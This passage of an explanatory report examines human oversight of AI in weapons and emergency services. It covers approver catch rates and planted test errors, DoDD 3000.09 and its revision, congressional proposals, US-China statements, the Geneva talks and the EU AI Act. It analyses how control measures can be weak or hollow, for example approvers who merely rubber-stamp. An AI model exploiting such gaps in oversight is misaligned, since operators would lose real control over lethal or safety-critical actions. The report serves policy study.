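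Managers can also set rules that stop people from using their own judgement. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin point out that standard procedures may require staff to trust an AI system more than its accuracy warrants. A soldier who follows such a procedure is not showing a personal bias, so training her to be more sceptical will achieve little unless her commanders change the procedure.

### Is an approver better than nobody?

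Dickerson argues in Military Times that a person whose only job is to approve a machine's actions is "not a safeguard but a design failure". He thinks the illusion of oversight is worse than no oversight, because it creates confidence without control. This is plausible if a designer leaves out other protections because they believe a person will catch any mistake. The Therac-25 operator's confirmation was supposed to guarantee safety, but it did not prevent the overdoses.

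Kahn agrees that a human in the loop can create a "false sense of security", but she is more hopeful about what organisations can do. She argues that armed forces can shape how people use AI through testing, training and doctrine, because they have unusual control over their users. The West Point results are consistent with this, and the cardiology trial shows that oversight can reduce errors when the overseer is skilled and well informed. Neither study tested people in a real crisis, when stress and lack of time would make checking harder.

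Whether an approver is worth having also depends on errors too rare for most experiments to measure. Suppose a program handles 10,000 cases a year, and an approver wrongly overrules it in 100 of them, doing 1 unit of harm each time. About once a year, the program makes a disastrous error that does 500 units of harm. If the approver catches half of these disasters, she prevents an average of 250 units of harm a year, well over the 100 she causes. She breaks even if she catches one in five, and does more harm than good if she catches only one in ten, which prevents just 50 units.

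A trial with a few hundred ordinary cases would probably contain no disasters. It would record the approver's small errors, and the program would look better off without her, no matter how many disasters she would catch outside the trial.

A supervisor can measure the approver's catch rate by planting errors among the real cases. Airport security services similarly insert images of weapons into the X-ray pictures that screeners see. If the supervisor planted 100 serious errors over a year and the approver caught 70, her true catch rate for errors of that kind would probably be between 60% and 80%, well above the one in five she needs. The planted errors would add only 1% to her workload. They would also give her a reason to keep looking, since she would meet a serious error about twice a week instead of once a year.

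During the drill, someone could mistake a planted case for a real one, as happened when a simulated attack reached NORAD's live warning screens in November 1979 and set off a false alarm. The software would have to remove every planted case before anyone could act on it. The approver's score would also cover only the kinds of error that the supervisor thought to plant. An approver might spot every farm trailer marked as a rocket launcher and still approve a strike on a clinic that the database listed as a barracks.

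## What do laws and agreements require of human control?

An organisation that uses an AI system can largely decide how much its staff must check, unless a law or agreement sets a minimum. For American weapons, the main rule is a Pentagon policy, which a defense secretary can rewrite.

### What the Pentagon requires

The US Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) is the current version of a directive first issued in 2012. It binds the US armed forces and the rest of the department, but no other country or US agency. It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

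US policy requires a person to assess the area and decide to deploy an autonomous weapon, which can then find and attack targets by itself. It doesn't require a human in the loop, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) adds that US policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons, contrary to some news reports.

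The directive is more specific about training and design. The armed services must certify that operators have been trained in what the weapon can do. The controls must show the weapon's status and give operators a clear way to switch off its functions. The weapon must complete an attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or get further input from an operator. A drone that has lost its radio link can't get that input, so it must break off if it strays outside its area, but it may continue while it is inside the area and on time.

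Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before it enters formal development, and it needs a second approval before troops can use it. A substantial change in the weapon's algorithms, targets, surroundings or expected enemy countermeasures requires a new review. Someone must also monitor the weapon for such changes while it is in use. Monitoring and reviewing changes is a sensible response to distribution shift, but three of the ten officials in GAO's review did not know whether anyone would monitor their system.

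The main exemptions from the senior review are for semi-autonomous weapons and for supervised defences that protect crewed ships and bases against sudden or massed attacks. The deputy defense secretary can also waive the review for urgent military need. A provision drafted in Congress, *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*, would require the defense secretary to give notice of such waivers.

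All the reviewers work for the Pentagon. The law requires the secretary to tell Congress's defence committees about any change to the directive within 30 days. It also requires a report every year until 2029 on which lethal autonomous weapons the United States has approved and deployed. Congress can ask questions about those reports but doesn't test the weapons.

### Who selected the target?

Semi-autonomous weapons skip the senior review, so it matters which weapons count as semi-autonomous. Such a weapon attacks only individual targets, or a specific group of targets, that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group, but a model of tank does not. By this definition, an interceptor that chases the Shahed its operator marked is semi-autonomous. The Russian drone in Zaporizhzhia would be autonomous if the Ukrainian investigators are right that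 its operators chose the place and its software chose the target.

The definition is less helpful when software proposes a target and a person approves it. The weapon remains semi-autonomous as long as the operator keeps control over the decision, and the directive sets no minimum for how carefully the operator must check the target. The definition also excludes systems that are not weapons. This probably includes Maven, which proposes targets but does not fire, even though a mistake there can determine where a missile lands.

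Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that the definitions should be updated, not replaced. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Trump's AI mandate* argues that definitions alone can't solve the problem and that human control should be built into the weapons. The proposals are compatible because the definitions determine which weapons get a review, and the built-in controls determine what an operator can do afterwards.

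### A directive under revision

In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump ordered the Pentagon on 5 June to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. No new version appears to have become public by early December, so the 2023 text is the latest one known.

The memorandum requires military AI to be robust, and its definition of robustness includes maintaining performance "outside intended operating conditions". But it sets no minimum level of performance, and it leaves the testing methods to the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that a rapid rewrite of the directive could compress testing and limit commanders' and operators' ability to use their judgement.

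Policy may have changed without a published update. In April the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine without announcing it, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The doctrine says that humans are currently in the loop, but envisions a move to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", which would put them on the loop. It adds that the speed of future war may require completely autonomous systems, but also warns against relying too much on AI without human oversight.

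A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. That may accurately describe current practice, but the directive doesn't require it.

A supplier can also try to impose human control by contract. AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026) reports that Anthropic, which makes the language model Claude, wanted assurances that the military would not use its technology in fully autonomous weapons or to spy on Americans. Hegseth insisted that the Pentagon be able to use it in any way it considered lawful. In February Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the company sued in March. The June memorandum also orders agencies to ensure that no company can block or disable an AI system the military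 depends on. A supplier that discovered a forbidden use could then make a legal case at most, because it could not switch the system off.

### Project Agincourt

On 30 September 2026 Hegseth signed a memorandum creating Project Agincourt to prepare a new military command for autonomous warfare by 1 October 2027. *Pentagon Seeks To Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* (2026), a summary by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, lists the tasks of the project's office: planning the command, recommending where to invest, and trying out a way of buying weapons that emphasises rapid testing and fielding. None of the tasks it lists concerns what an operator must do before a weapon attacks.

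*Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a follow-up memo of 30 November. The memo set deadlines of 4 December for telling the armed services to create careers in robotics and 7 January for nominating a commander. Specialist careers could make operators more skilled, because they would spend years working with these weapons instead of learning them alongside another job.

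Faster buying is more of a worry. A new autonomous weapon will still need either two senior approvals, an exemption or a waiver, unless the rewritten directive changes that. A commander with an October 2027 deadline will have a reason to ask for waivers.

### What Congress might add

Congress could turn the Pentagon's policy into law, which a defence secretary could not rewrite alone. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee completed a draft on 10 June as part of the annual defence bill. The draft keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but gives more detail on what this involves. Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, stop it and take manual control. The system would have to log the data and logic behind its choice of targets, and the Pentagon would keep a record of failures and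 near misses.

Such records might have shown whether AI played a part in the 2024 strikes in Iraq, which the Pentagon could not determine.

The draft includes substantial parts of a bill by Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam. It also includes a bill by Kelly and Senator Tom Cotton that would have the Pentagon assess how AI affects the skills troops need to keep. The assessment could show which skills crews should practise without AI, though it wouldn't restore those already lost.

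The draft relies on the Pentagon's operational test office to check that weapons work in realistic conditions. The Pentagon has proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds. The draft would also create a robotics command that could run operational tests itself, so the organisation that wants a weapon in service might also judge whether it is ready. In mid-October it was still unclear whether the final bill would include this provision. The House version of the defence bill is less detailed and leaves more to the Pentagon.

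Three House members introduced a separate bill on 17 July, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). It would require "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop" for any intentionally lethal use of an autonomous or AI-enabled weapon. Because any one of these would be enough, the bill could allow a weapon to fire by itself while a person watches. For the first five years, commanders would also have to verify AI-generated targets with a source that isn't AI. The bill exempts missile defence, where there may be no time to check.

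### Nuclear weapons and "major" military action

In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their accounts of the meeting. The affirmation is a political statement rather than a treaty, and neither side can inspect the other's command software.

The statement also covers only the final decision. People already controlled that decision in the false alarms of 1979 to 1983, and the danger came from wrong information and having only a few minutes to judge it. A president who ordered a launch because of an AI system's false warning would still be in control under the 2024 statement. The Senate draft has a similar gap. It would ban using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but not for choosing nuclear targets. A bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would prohibit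 both.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a wider understanding to CNBC on 20 November 2026, after Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he first said the leaders had agreed that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous in major military actions. Later in the interview, he said both sides agreed that no major operation should be launched without a human involved.

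The broader commitment would require a person's involvement in each decision by an armed drone. Under the narrower one, a general could order an offensive and leave thousands of drones to choose their own targets. The report does not quote the agreement or any Chinese official, define "major", or say how compliance would be checked, so it is unclear what China believes it agreed to.

Even a clear ban on launching major operations without a human decision might not stop the drone boats in the disputed strait, because no single response by a boat is a major operation. Their responses to each other could still escalate into a battle between the two countries that no person decided to start.

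### Two more years of talks in Geneva

The United Nations has discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as blinding lasers. At a meeting in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026, the convention's members gave a group of government experts two years to draw up an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons and recommend whether it should be legally binding, Anews reports. They did not agree to negotiate a treaty, although Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding one by the end of 2026.

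The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a "significant achievement" and said a treaty was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the missed opportunity. It wants states to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and to restrict the rest. In October, 163 states had backed a General Assembly committee resolution calling for negotiations.

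The United States, Russia and Israel have long resisted a new treaty and argued that existing humanitarian law already covers these weapons. All three voted against a General Assembly resolution on the subject in 2025. The convention's members decide by consensus, so a few states can block what most of the others want. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) reports that several states pressed for binding language on "context-appropriate human judgment and control" at the experts' meeting in March, but views remained sharply divided.

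For now the talks place no new duty on anyone. A binding protocol would apply only to states that joined it, and the convention has no inspectors. The protocol would also have to define "unpredictable" for a weapon that uses machine learning. Because such a weapon can pass its tests and still fail in unfamiliar conditions, the protocol would have to cover where an army may use it as well as how it is built.

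### Emergency calls under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, has more detailed requirements for civilian systems. Its list of high-risk uses includes programs that assess emergency calls, set priorities for police, fire and ambulance crews, or triage emergency patients. The list also includes safety components in the supply of water, so it might cover the dam's controller if the reservoir provides drinking water.

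Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, notice when it behaves strangely, interpret its output, overrule it and stop it. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

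Awareness of automation bias may not be enough to prevent it. Research on oversight supports designs that make people verify the output independently. The Act requires something like this for remote facial recognition, where two people must separately confirm a match, with some exceptions. It has no such rule for emergency calls, perhaps because a second check would delay the ambulance.

Developers of call-rating programs can generally certify their own compliance. National authorities can investigate later and fine companies up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. For large firms, the higher of the two is the limit. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses. For AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as many medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028.

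The Act doesn't apply to AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A program that finds damaged buildings could therefore be subject to Article 14 when a fire service uses it to send out crews, but exempt when an army uses it to plan strikes.

### Time, information, skill and authority

The table compares the rules with what an overseer needs to catch an error. It includes the two American proposals, which were not yet law when Liang and Axios described them.

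| Rule | Enough time | Independent information | Skill | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Only for weapons classed as operator-supervised | Status reports from the weapon itself | Certified training | Controls to switch functions off |
| Senate draft | No minimum reported | Monitoring data from the system itself | A study of lost skills | Power to stop the weapon or take manual control |
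| House bill of July | No minimum reported | A non-AI check of targets for five years | None reported | Oversight or approval |
| US-China understandings | None reported | None reported | None reported | A person decides on nuclear use and is involved in major operations |
| EU AI Act | No minimum | Help with interpreting the output, but no outside source | Competence and training | Power to overrule and stop the system |

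Authority is the easiest of these to write into a rule, and time is the hardest. Every rule in the table provides some authority. Under the directive, a weapon counts as operator-supervised only if its operator can stop an attack before it does unacceptable damage. A weapon that fails this test is not banned, but it falls into another class, which normally needs the senior review.

California requires driverless car companies to answer emergency officials within 30 seconds, but this rule does not guarantee the person who answers any time to think. No single minimum time for a decision would suit both missile defence and building checks. Regulators could instead limit how many cases one person handles, but none of these rules does so. An ambulance service could comply with Article 14 all year and still leave one dispatcher with 1,450 referrals after an earthquake.

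The other weak point is independent information. The House bill comes closest to securing it, but a source that isn't AI can still be wrong. At Minab, a commander could have checked Maven's recommendation against the outdated database entry, found that they matched, and arguably met the bill's requirement. To expose the error, the law would have had to require a recent source that did not depend on that entry, such as a new photograph examined by someone who could recognize a school playground from above.
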